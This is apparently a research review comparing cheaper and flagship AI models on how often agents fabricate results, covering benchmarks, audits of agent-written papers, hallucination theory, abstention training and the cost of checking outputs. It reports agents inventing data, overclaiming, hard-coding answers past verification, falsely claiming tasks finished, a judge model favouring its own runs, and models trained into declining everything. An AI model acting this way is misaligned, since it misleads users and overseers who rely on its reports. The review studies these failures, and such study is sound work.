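Researchers planted the obstacles in many of the experiments so far and wrote most of the tasks themselves. Reports from everyday use could show how often agents invent results when nobody has planted an obstacle. Several such reports appeared in 2026, but only one compares cheap and expensive models on the same requests. In that comparison, OpenAI's cheap model invented results as rarely as its expensive one, while two of Google's cheaper models did so most often.

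### Real requests on nine models

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the first message from each of 178 user sessions on K-Dense Web, an online service that runs scientific tasks with an AI agent. Most of the messages (70%) had files attached. Between 6 and 12 August, the researchers ran each request once on each of nine models, for 1,602 runs in total. Every model had the same minimal harness, with a command line, file tools and web search.

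Three LLM judges then read a digest of each run, opened the files it left, and tagged any failures from a list of 16. The tag for fabricated results covers numbers the agent never computed, such as placeholders or simulated data passed off as real, so it is close to the narrow meaning of fabrication used here. The overclaiming tag is much broader and applies whenever the final answer overstates the quality, completeness or certainty of the work.

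The judges tagged 31.4% of their assessments for overclaiming and 5.5% for fabricated results. In the table, the first three percentages are shares of assessments and the last two are shares of runs. "Stopped early" means the agent declared itself done while major work remained. "Cut off" means the run ended before the agent had finished, usually because the model's context window was full.

| Model | Cost per task | Fabricated results | Overclaiming | Stopped early | Cut off | No file left |
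|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $8.51 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $6.69 | 3.0% | 32.6% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | $2.42 | 5.8% | 34.6% | 15.2% | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | $1.11 | 2.2% | 31.8% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $0.82 | 21.3% | 68.2% | 8.4% | 0% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open) | $0.40 | 2.2% | 27.3% | 21.5% | 64.6% | 74.7% |
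| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $0.38 | 4.7% | 27.5% | 6.0% | 11.2% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.15 | 0.4% | 9.7% | 7.7% | 1.7% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open) | $0.02 | 9.6% | 44.2% | 40.4% | 7.9% | 73.0% |

Across the nine models, cost is only weakly correlated with how often a model invents results (rank correlation of about −0.2). Gemini 3.6 Flash is in the middle of the price range and has by far the highest rate. Luna, the second-cheapest model, ties with Sol, the most expensive, for the lowest rate.

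Nemotron's low fabrication rate is less impressive than it looks, because almost two-thirds of its runs were cut off, often before it had written anything. If all of its fabrications came from the other runs, its rate in those runs would be about 6%. Cut-off runs explain less of Gemma's result. Its median run had one tool call, and it used the command line in only 43% of runs, so it often answered scientific requests without computing anything.

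The agent left no file in 47.9% of all runs, but many requests needed only a written answer, so these runs were not necessarily incomplete. The judges considered output files unnecessary in about a third of their assessments and tagged a required file as missing in 22.6%. In 37.5% of the runs without files, a majority of the judges rated the work fully successful, not much below the 42.4% for runs with files.

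#### Sol, Luna and the choice of judges

Sol and Luna come from the same maker and generation and ran in the same harness, so comparing them isolates the effect of tier better than most of the comparisons in earlier sections. Luna cost about a fifty-seventh as much per task. A majority of judges rated 60% of its runs fully successful, compared with 71% for Sol, and it stopped early somewhat more often. Each model received the fabrication tag in about 2 of 534 assessments. These results show no sign that Luna invented more than Sol, although with 178 runs its true fabrication rate could be as high as about 4%.

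Sol was one of the three judges, so Brueckner and colleagues measured how far it favoured its own work. Sol gave its own runs an average of 7.90 out of 10 and the other models' runs 5.06, a gap of 2.84 points. The other two judges also rated Sol's runs higher than the rest, but by 2.01 points. Sol therefore favoured its own runs by an extra 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place in the overall ranking. It also ranked Luna second of the nine models, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth.

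This bias probably can't explain Luna's low rates. Even if Sol never tagged Luna for anything, the other two judges tagged overclaiming in at most 14.6% of their assessments of Luna and fabricated results in at most 0.6%, which are still low rates. The comparison between Luna and Claude Opus 5 is much less secure, because Sol scored Opus unusually harshly, giving it 6.40 when the other judges gave 8.15 and 8.29. If Sol had tagged every Opus run for overclaiming, its tags alone would account for Opus's entire 32.6% rate. Nothing suggests it went that far, but the published rates aren't split by judge, so it's unclear from them whether Opus really overclaims more than Luna. Gemini's 68.2% rate is too high for any two judges to have produced on their own.

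The measured rate of overclaiming also depends on how many judges have to agree. At least one judge tagged it in 54.4% of runs, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%. No human scored the runs, so nobody knows which rate a scientist would agree with.

All the researchers work for K-Dense, which sells the service that the requests came from. They did not help build any of the nine models, so they have no obvious reason to favour one. But they have a reason to find that models fall short on their own, because K-Dense adds its own tools and instructions to the models it uses. The study tested the models without those additions. The requests are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test on newer models.

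### What complete records catch and miss

K-Bench replayed real requests, but no user saw the results. In some other projects, agents published their work with the files behind it, so other people and agents could check it. None of these projects compares cheaper and frontier models, but they help show which errors a reviewer can find with a good record of the work.

The largest project ran for twelve weeks, ending in November 2026. Its preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists* by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, describes 936 agents from 35 laboratories that produced 936 studies, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. People chose the topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

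According to Maier, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory posted a total of 32 corrections to their own claims before publishing. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give an error rate, because an agent can correct only the mistakes it notices. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

A ledger like this should make it hard to report a number that appears in no file, but it can't show that the right procedure produced the file. An agent that edited the project's journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each. In one, a script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer. In another, the part that was supposed to verify the answers looked them up instead. The numbers in both could still match their output files, so a complete ledger doesn't rule out hard-coded results. Three out of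 three is a small sample, compatible with a true rate of serious problems as low as 29%.

An agent also sorted serious criticisms from trivial ones by running code. It tested 276 of the journal referees' criticisms on the studies' own data. About half of the 156 major criticisms (77) and a fifth of the 120 minor ones (24) proved serious enough to reverse a study's main finding. These are shares of criticisms, not of papers with a wrong conclusion.

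Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) led with the finding that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Maier adds that the advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results, and that the judges were two Gemini models that read only the text of the papers. Reading only the text is a poor way to detect invented results, as the audits of finished papers found.

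About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, but Maier gives no failure rates by model. Such rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because laboratories that used different models could also have given their agents different topics and budgets.

#### Expert reviewers and FARS

In the FARS project, the company Analemma ran its automated research system for 417 hours and published all 166 papers it produced, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Human experts checked the papers. The system also had safeguards: the harness gave the agent one experiment at a time and checked that the outputs were complete, and the writing stage compared numbers with their source files.

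Fifty-five volunteer experts then reviewed 140 of the papers against the agents' files. They recorded an integrity violation in 47 of their 282 reviews (16.7%), affecting 39 papers (27.9%). Twenty-one reviews described fabricated results, and 16 of those also recorded a violation. Another 22 described methods or baselines that the agent had made up, and 20 of those also recorded a violation. The safeguards did not eliminate invention, and nobody can tell how much they prevented without comparing FARS with a version that lacks them.

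The reviewers found problems far more often than FabScore did, mainly because FabScore's 0.4% for FARS papers is a share of claims rather than of papers. The reviewers' counts are uncertain, though. They reported 47 violations across 39 papers, so in at least 31 of those papers only one reviewer reported a violation, even though most papers had two or three reviewers. Some reviewers probably missed problems that others found, and some may have treated an ordinary weakness as a violation. Reviewers also chose which papers to read. *FARS* gives no breakdown by model, so the audit can't show whether a cheaper model would have done worse.

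#### Correct tables and a false account

An agent can also report every number correctly but invent the explanation. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a session on 3 September in which Claude Fable 5, then one of the most expensive models on sale, was helping to prepare the paper. The agent presented accurate tables from the experiment's result files, but it also made three unsupported statements about the paper. It gave the wrong purpose for one of the scripts, said that the study had no test requiring long chains of look-ups when it did, and wrote a mock hostile review based on a panel of models without checking which models were in it.

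Sánchez noticed that the agent's account of the experiment was inconsistent, checked it against the documents, and found that they didn't match. That mismatch is the evidence of what went wrong. When challenged, the agent replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine," but this isn't independent evidence, since a model can also produce an apology on request.

This is one session, and Sánchez explicitly declines to treat it as a rate. It shows that an expensive model can make this kind of error, but not whether a cheaper one would have done the same. A checker that only traces numbers to files would have approved the whole response.

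### What the makers measure

Companies that build models are well placed to compare tiers, because they can run their whole range on the same tasks in the same harness. Much of what they publish about small models, however, concerns ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) lists scores on GDPval-AA, a test of knowledge work, of 1620 for Haiku 5.5, 735 for Haiku 4.5, 1437 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 1840 for Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 scored far higher than Haiku 4.5, the small Claude model in the engineering and tool-fault experiments, but a model can become much more capable without becoming more likely to report its failures.

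Makers also publish system cards, which report safety tests done before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 summarises tests of the model as an agent, including whether it carries out malicious requests, how well it could run a covert influence campaign, and whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack it. None of these tests measures whether the agent reports its work truthfully. The summary compares Opus 5.5 mainly with Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, all Opus-class models or above. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly compares them with their predecessors and Opus 5.

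To compare model tiers, a company would have to test its flagship and its small model on the same tasks and report honesty rates both per claim and per run.

### Easier work and unnoticed errors

Usage records alone can't fill this gap, because people don't assign tasks to models at random. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for quick, repetitive work such as summaries and database queries, and its *Claude Haiku 5.5* page also lists classification, extraction and routing. A model has fewer chances to invent a result in these tasks than in a long analysis. If users follow this advice, the cheaper model will get easier work and its failure rate will be misleadingly low.

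The effect can reverse a comparison. In this made-up example, the cheap model invents results twice as often as the expensive one on both easy and hard tasks.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results on easy tasks | 4% | 2% |
| Invented results on hard tasks | 24% | 12% |
| Share of its tasks that are easy | 90% | 20% |
| Invented results overall | 6% | 10% |
| Share of those that users notice | 50% | 20% |
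| Rate that users report | 3% | 2% |

The cheap model's overall rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%, while the expensive model's is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%. The cheap model's rate is lower only because it gets easier work. If users then check the cheap model's work more carefully, its reported rate becomes higher than the expensive model's. Someone who saw only the last row would pick the right model by luck and think both were far more reliable than they are.

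K-Bench's results suggest how much the mix of tasks can affect a comparison between models. Attached files lowered Gemma's average score by about 1.5 points out of 10 and had almost no effect on Sol's. On the same 178 requests, Sol led Gemma by about 4.2 points. If Gemma had received only the requests without files, and Sol only those with files, Sol's lead would have shrunk to 3.1 points. Luna's average barely changed with attachments, so the mix of tasks would distort a comparison between Sol and Luna much less.

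Users also have few clues about which answers to check. All nine models in K-Bench scored higher on communication than on scientific accuracy, so a clear, well-organised answer is weak evidence of a correct one. Stated confidence isn't much better. Sánchez gave six leading models questions whose answers were buried among irrelevant documents and asked how confident they were. The models gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of the wrong answers they rated. That share fell to about half after a review found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers.

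Sánchez caught Fable 5's mistakes because they contradicted the design of a familiar experiment. A user asking the same agent about an unfamiliar dataset might have had nothing to check its account against. Users are therefore likely to report errors that contradict what they already know, and to leave invented results that match their expectations unreported.

Usage records are even harder to interpret when a system combines models. Anthropic also recommends Haiku 5.5 as a subagent, a helper that does part of the work for a larger model such as Opus 5.5. If the helper invents a value and the larger model copies it into the report, the error will appear under the more expensive model in any record that lists only the main model.

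## Explanations for why cheaper models might invent more results

A cheap model may invent more results than an expensive one because it gets stuck more often, or because it is more likely to make something up once it is stuck. Comparisons that mix these two causes can reach opposite conclusions, which partly explains why the studies so far disagree.

### Getting stuck and making something up

A required step is unmet if the agent could not complete it, like the biologist's replication step when the second laboratory's file was missing. If agents invent results only in runs with an unmet step, then:

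per-run fabrication rate = (share of runs with an unmet step) × (share of those runs in which the agent invents a result)

The table applies this to three hypothetical models. The last column assumes that a run with no unmet steps ends in a genuine report, and that any other run ends in either an invented result or an honest stop.

| Model | Runs with an unmet step | Of those, runs with an invented result | Invented results, of all runs | Invented results, of finished reports |
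|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 20% | 6% | 8% |
| Weak | 80% | 20% | 16% | 44% |
| Very weak, usually stops | 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 49% |

The strong and weak models are equally likely to invent a result when they get stuck, so the whole gap between their per-run rates of invented results (6% and 16%) comes from ability. The very weak model gets stuck most often but has the lowest per-run rate, because it nearly always stops when stuck. Its finished reports are still the least trustworthy, since almost as many are invented as genuine.

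The formula leaves out results that an agent invents without needing to, which Yang and colleagues rarely saw.

Kaynar and colleagues' tool-fault experiment gives rough estimates of how often each model gets stuck and how often it then gives a wrong answer, if every run without a correct answer counts as stuck. The small Llama got stuck in 81% of runs and gave a wrong answer in 32% of those, compared with 67% and 28% for the larger one, so both factors contributed to the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 got stuck about equally often (37% and 32% of runs), so ability can't explain much of the difference in how often they then gave a wrong answer (51% for Haiku and 17% for DeepSeek).

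### Why models produce false statements

The best-known theory of invented answers comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They compare producing statements with a task that sounds easier, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can do this sorting if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives the statement a probability above some cutoff. If the sorting goes wrong, the model must also produce errors. Their bound is:

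error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and the cutoff is 1/|E|. The factor of two arises because valid statements make up half of the sorting test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

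Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The cutoff is 1/364, so the sorting rule labels every date invalid. The only mislabeled date is the true one, which makes up half of the test, so the sorting error is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model states a date anyway, it is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%.

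For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This bound applies to models of every size.

Model size can matter for facts that do follow a pattern, because a small model may be unable to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't determine whether "out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word that shows which is correct came too early in the sentence. Such a model gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it trains on.

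Like the unseen birthday, the result of an experiment that an agent never ran appears in no training data, so even the largest model can only guess it. The theory explains why a made-up result is usually wrong, but not why an agent writes one instead of stopping. Kalai and colleagues point out that errors are not inevitable after pretraining, because a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make one.

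The 2025 theory builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a correct but entirely new finding would count as a hallucination. The 2025 theory avoids this problem by taking the division into valid and invalid statements as given.

### Why grading can reward a guess

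Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, any guess has a 10% chance of being right. One model replies "I don't know" to all 40, and the other guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Points for a wrong answer | Score of the model that admits ignorance | Score of the model that guesses |
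|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| −1 | 60 | 28 |
| −3 | 60 | −44 |

When a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores 0, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1 point, and above 75% when it is 3. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

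OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

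The same reasoning applies to an agent that can't finish its last step. On most of the benchmarks described earlier, the agent fails if it stops and reports that it couldn't finish, but it might pass if it invents a result. Even if the grader catches every invented result, stopping scores no higher, because both get zero.

This argument describes what would maximise a score. It doesn't prove that training on such scores made today's models guess. It also doesn't explain by itself why small models would invent more results than flagship ones, since both are ranked on the same leaderboards. It could explain the gap indirectly, because a weaker model is unsure more often and so has more chances to guess.

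#### Telling the model how it will be scored

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 factual questions. When the prompt explained the scoring, the models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose. Even so, when the penalty for an error was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

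One simple safeguard is to have the model answer only if two independent attempts agree. This lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary accuracy scoring without stated rules, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a 1-point penalty. A company that wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would therefore have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

Small models seem to respond much less to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result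 for a wider range of models, which answered almost every question even when the stated penalties made it better to decline most of them.

These results suggest that stating the rules in a prompt isn't enough to stop a model from guessing. They don't refute the theory, because a model that learned to guess in training may keep guessing when a prompt gives it different rules.

### Five explanations and their predictions

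Several mechanisms could make cheaper models invent more results, and each would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| More unmet steps | Models that get stuck equally often invent equally often |
| Poorer knowledge of their own limits | Cheaper models less often recognise that they can't do a task |
| Completion bias from training | Models invent results even without pressure to finish, and different training changes the rate at the same size |
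| Loss of instructions over long runs | The same model invents more in longer runs |
| Harness mismatch | The gap narrows when each model runs in software that suits it |

#### More unmet steps

The best support comes from Qiu and colleagues' physics tasks, where agents made up data files after their simulations crashed or ran too slowly. Deng's experiment is evidence to the contrary, because the strongest of its three models falsely declared success most often.

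Smaller models tend to leave more work unfinished, though not in strict order of size. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compares Qwen3.5 models on long technical tasks. On the hardest tasks, the models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters each failed all 12 of their runs, and the 27-billion model solved one. On easier tasks, the 27-billion model solved 17 of 18 runs, the 4-billion model 14, and the 9-billion model 12.

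Training can make up for much of a difference in model size. In *AgenticQwen* (2026), extra training on tool use raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 23.8 to 47.4, close to that of a general model with 235 billion parameters. A small model with suitable training might therefore get stuck no more often than a much larger one.

#### Poorer knowledge of their own limits

OpenAI argues that a small model can find it easier than a larger one to recognise what it can't do, although weaker models might seem likely to be worse at this. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

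*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a difference between tiers. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, in which the agent should carry out one task and decline the other because of a single change, such as two documents that now contradict each other. Among pairs where the model had completed the ordinary task, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly declined the altered one 62% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 65% and Claude Opus 4.7 78%, all in the same harness. The more expensive models were also newer versions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of tier from that of release date. Haiku also did slightly better than GPT-5.5 (60%) and much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro (42%).

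The strongest evidence against this explanation is that models often recognise a limit but don't act on it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested 12 models on questions that nobody could reliably answer, such as whether a price would be higher in 30 days. Given only the question, the models made a prediction 6.5% of the time. When the prompt also included a professional-looking panel of market figures, they did so 54% of the time. Yet when they first had to classify the question, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time, and then made predictions for only 0.4% of the questions they had labelled that way. Rates of answering ranged from 0% to 100% across the models and did not correspond to their ability.

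In a separate comparison, Aggarwal found that a panel of made-up numbers raised the rate from 24.5% to 36.8%, nearly as much as a genuine panel did (to 37.6%). A research agent working with tables of intermediate results might similarly state a conclusion that those tables can't support.

#### Completion bias

The best evidence for completion bias is that the models Yang and colleagues tested made up data about as often without orders to finish as with them. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made up data about as often as the open-weight models, so this bias doesn't explain why cheaper models would be worse.

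If makers put more work into correcting the bias in their flagship models, that could explain a gap between those models and cheaper ones. Yang and colleagues blame a lack of training in honest refusal, but they did not train a model to test this.

#### Loss of instructions over long runs

Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents invented data because the ban on doing so lost its influence over hours of work. The best support is indirect and comes from Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). Roig asked 35 open-weight models about people and details that did not appear in a set of documents, so any specific answer was made up. The rate of such answers nearly tripled when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The strongest evidence against the explanation is Lee and colleagues' audit, which compared runs by the same agent and found no link between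 a run's length and its integrity.

Long runs might also do harm by filling the history with the agent's own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes how errors in the history make further errors more likely. Removing the earlier history reduced this effect, but telling the model to check its answers did not fully solve it.

Expensive models also become less accurate on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates chains of physical events. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step chains was about a fifth of its score on short ones, but the drop was much smaller when it ran in Codex. These scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether models invented more results as the chains grew.

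#### Harness mismatch

Gurram's parser problem is the clearest case of a harness causing a model to invent results. But when Brueckner and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna in the same harness, Gemini invented results far more often. A shared harness may still suit some models better than others, but this comparison gives no sign that it puts cheaper models in general at a disadvantage.

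However, an unsuitable harness can do much more damage to a small model. *EffGen* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5 models on a set of mathematics problems, both without a harness and with one called Smolagents.

| Qwen2.5 model | Correct, no harness | Correct, Smolagents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 55% | 11% |
| 7 billion | 66% | 16% |
| 14 billion | 68% | 20% |
| 32 billion | 73% | 68% |

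Testing only with Smolagents would make the 32-billion-parameter model look more than three times as capable as the 14-billion one, but without Smolagents they differ by five percentage points. The smaller models' extra failures with Smolagents would also give them many more occasions to invent results, although *EffGen* measured correct answers and not inventions.

### Model family and release date

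When a cheap model is compared with an expensive one, the two usually also differ in maker, release date or both, and either difference can matter more than size. In Roig's test with the shorter documents, GLM 4.5 made up answers to about 2% of the questions, its smaller version GLM 4.5 Air to between 3% and 6%, and the much larger DeepSeek V3 to about 29%. Roig concludes that a model's family predicts invented answers better than its size does.

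Model size doesn't have a consistent effect even within a family. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested whether agents recognise that a task is impossible with the tools they have. Of the Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 families, one got better at this as models got larger and the other got worse. Moon's results are also mixed. When the prompt included the scoring rule but didn't suggest a way to decline, OLMo 2 declined 6% of the questions at 7 billion parameters and 36% at 32 billion. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 declined 70%, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 declined 67%.

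Newer models usually finish more work. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) finds that larger Qwen3.5 models did better than smaller ones, but that a model's generation mattered more than its size. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model passed about 28% of the scenarios, twice as many as the 14-billion-parameter model from the previous generation.

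Newer releases are not always more honest. Yang and Wang saw a large improvement from Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5, but GLM 4.6 made up answers to 7% to 9% of Roig's questions, several times as many as GLM 4.5 did. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models got better at declining tasks, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at declining them.

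None of these comparisons within a model family measures invented results in research tasks that last for hours. The closest is Brueckner and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on scientific requests, which found no gap between the two. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, so the test compares tiers rather than parameter counts.

### Training models to stop honestly

If training largely determines what a stuck model does, developers should be able to reduce invention without making the model bigger. Several experiments have done this, mostly on short questions.

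*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) covers agents that search for information before they answer. When unanswerable questions made up 20% of the material for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the agent declined 29% of test questions, up from 0.5%. Wrong answers fell from about 52% to 28%, but correct answers also fell, from 47% to 43%. Training the agent to copy examples of good refusals worked less well. It then declined only 11% to 13% of questions, whether those examples made up 10% or 30% of its training data.

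Very small models can learn to decline unanswerable questions too. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then made no predictions on any of the original market questions, but still answered questions that the data could settle. The training worked only when the model could reason before answering. Under a rigid output format, one trained version gave a prediction for all 48 unanswerable questions.

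Moon saw a similar weakness in a 7-billion-parameter model. After training, the model answered only 1% of questions when the prompt asked for more than 75% confidence, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Research pipelines often require a bare number or a fixed table, which could undo this kind of training in the same way.

Training a model to decline requests can also make it decline too many. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six recent methods that use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse or ask for missing information, and cites work on "abstention collapse", in which a model learns to decline everything. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a milder version, in which agents that learned to decline some requests also did less in general. The effect was stronger in smaller models.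 Such training could turn a small model that invents too much into one like the very weak model in the first table, which rarely invents a result because it rarely finishes anything.

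## Choosing a cheaper agent and checking its work

A cheaper model saves money only if its results still cost less after someone has checked them. The more often a model fails, the more failures a person has to read for each result worth keeping. Benchmark results give a rough idea of when this extra checking cancels out the saving.

### The price of a check

In Autonomous Science Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 5 of its 18 trials for a total of $6.91, and GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of 18 for $190.22. If a buyer checks every output, at a cost of *c* dollars each, a good result costs:

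- Luna: (6.91 + 18*c*) / 5
- Astra: (190.22 + 18*c*) / 13

Luna and Astra cost the same when *c*, the cost of one check, is $5.98. Luna is cheaper below that, and Astra is cheaper above it. At $60 an hour, $6 pays for six minutes of a scientist's time. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Terra, which passed 8 trials for $51.57.

| Cost of one check | Luna, per good result | Terra | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
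| $0 | $1.38 | $6.45 | $14.63 |
| $1 | $4.98 | $8.70 | $16.02 |
| $6 | $22.98 | $19.95 | $22.94 |
| $30 | $109.38 | $73.95 | $56.17 |
| $100 | $361.38 | $231.45 | $153.09 |

Terra is the cheapest of the three models to use when a check costs between $3.75 and $9.46, so comparing only the models with the lowest and highest prices would miss the best choice in that range.

The calculation assumes that checks are perfect, that they cost the same for every model, that all tasks are equally valuable, and that failures aren't apparent without a check. The last assumption fits this benchmark fairly well. All 180 of Wen and Liu's trials ended with a predictive model in a valid format, so a failed trial looked much like a successful one.

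The $6 break-even figure is also imprecise because it comes from so few trials. Luna's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 53%. Even if Astra's rate were known exactly, that range would put the break-even point between just over $1 and nearly $30.

### Honest stops and missed errors

If an agent stops and reports that it failed, the buyer doesn't need to check its work. If both models reported a share *h* of their failures, the break-even point would rise to $5.98 / (1 − *h*), which is about $12 if they reported half and about $60 if they reported 90%. If they reported every failure, Luna would be cheaper by $13.25 per good result, regardless of what a check cost.

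Reporting failures is worth more in the cheaper model because that model fails more often. The break-even point would be about $14.50 if Luna alone reported half of its failures, and $5.50 if Astra alone did. Needless stops would offset some of this benefit, since each one lowers the pass rate.

Real checks also miss errors. If a check caught four out of five bad results, the buyer would keep 5 good and 2.6 bad results from Luna's 18 trials, so about a third of the accepted results would be wrong. From Astra's trials, the buyer would keep 13 good results and 1 bad one, so about 7% would be wrong. The formula leaves out the cost of acting on a wrong result, which could easily exceed the cost of the model.

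### When the flagship keeps running

The same calculation gives a very different answer for *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, many of them in science and engineering. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 solved 15 tasks for about $285, and GPT-6 Astra solved 37 for about $30,581. Including checks, Hunyuan hy4 costs less per solved task than Astra if each check costs less than about $265. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 32 tasks for about $5,200, is the cheapest of the three by that measure when a check costs between about $53 and $2,040.

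Astra cost so much partly because the harness tested the work whenever an agent declared a task finished and sent the agent back if the work failed. Astra spent an average of $664 on each task it never solved and $101 on each one it solved. It found nearly all of its solutions in the first hour. Across all the models, the first hour accounted for only 18% of spending. If Astra's spending followed the same pattern, stopping it after an hour would have cut its bill to about $5,500 and the break-even point to about $50, so a time limit can matter as much as the choice of model.

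These costs are estimated from list prices, without the discount for repeated input, so they are higher than the real bills. Many of the researchers work for Tencent, which makes hy4.

The benchmark gives another reason not to rely on an agent's claim that it has finished a task: 92% of these claims came in runs that never passed. That share is inflated because an agent could make the claim many times in one run. Still, Astra first claimed to have finished after a median of seven minutes and averaged 24 claims per unsolved run. Four other models, including hy4, the cheapest, often waited at least an hour and a half and averaged between 3 and 14 claims per unsolved run.

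### Tracing a number to its source

Automatic checks favour cheap models because they lower the cost of finding a failure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one for the numbers in a finished paper. It is an ordinary program with no language model in it, and it works in four steps:

1. Collect the numbers. The program lists every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, with the words around it. It does the same for the agent's result files, using the labels there. It ignores code and notes, because a number in those doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
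2. Match the value. A reported 0.8749 matches 0.87487 in a file, because the second rounds to the first.
3. Match the context. The program counts the words that the paper's context and the file's label share. It divides this by the square root of the number of words in the paper's context times the number of different words in the two together. With eight words in the paper, four in the label and three in common, the score is 3 / √(8 × 9), or 0.35. The program requires at least 0.12.
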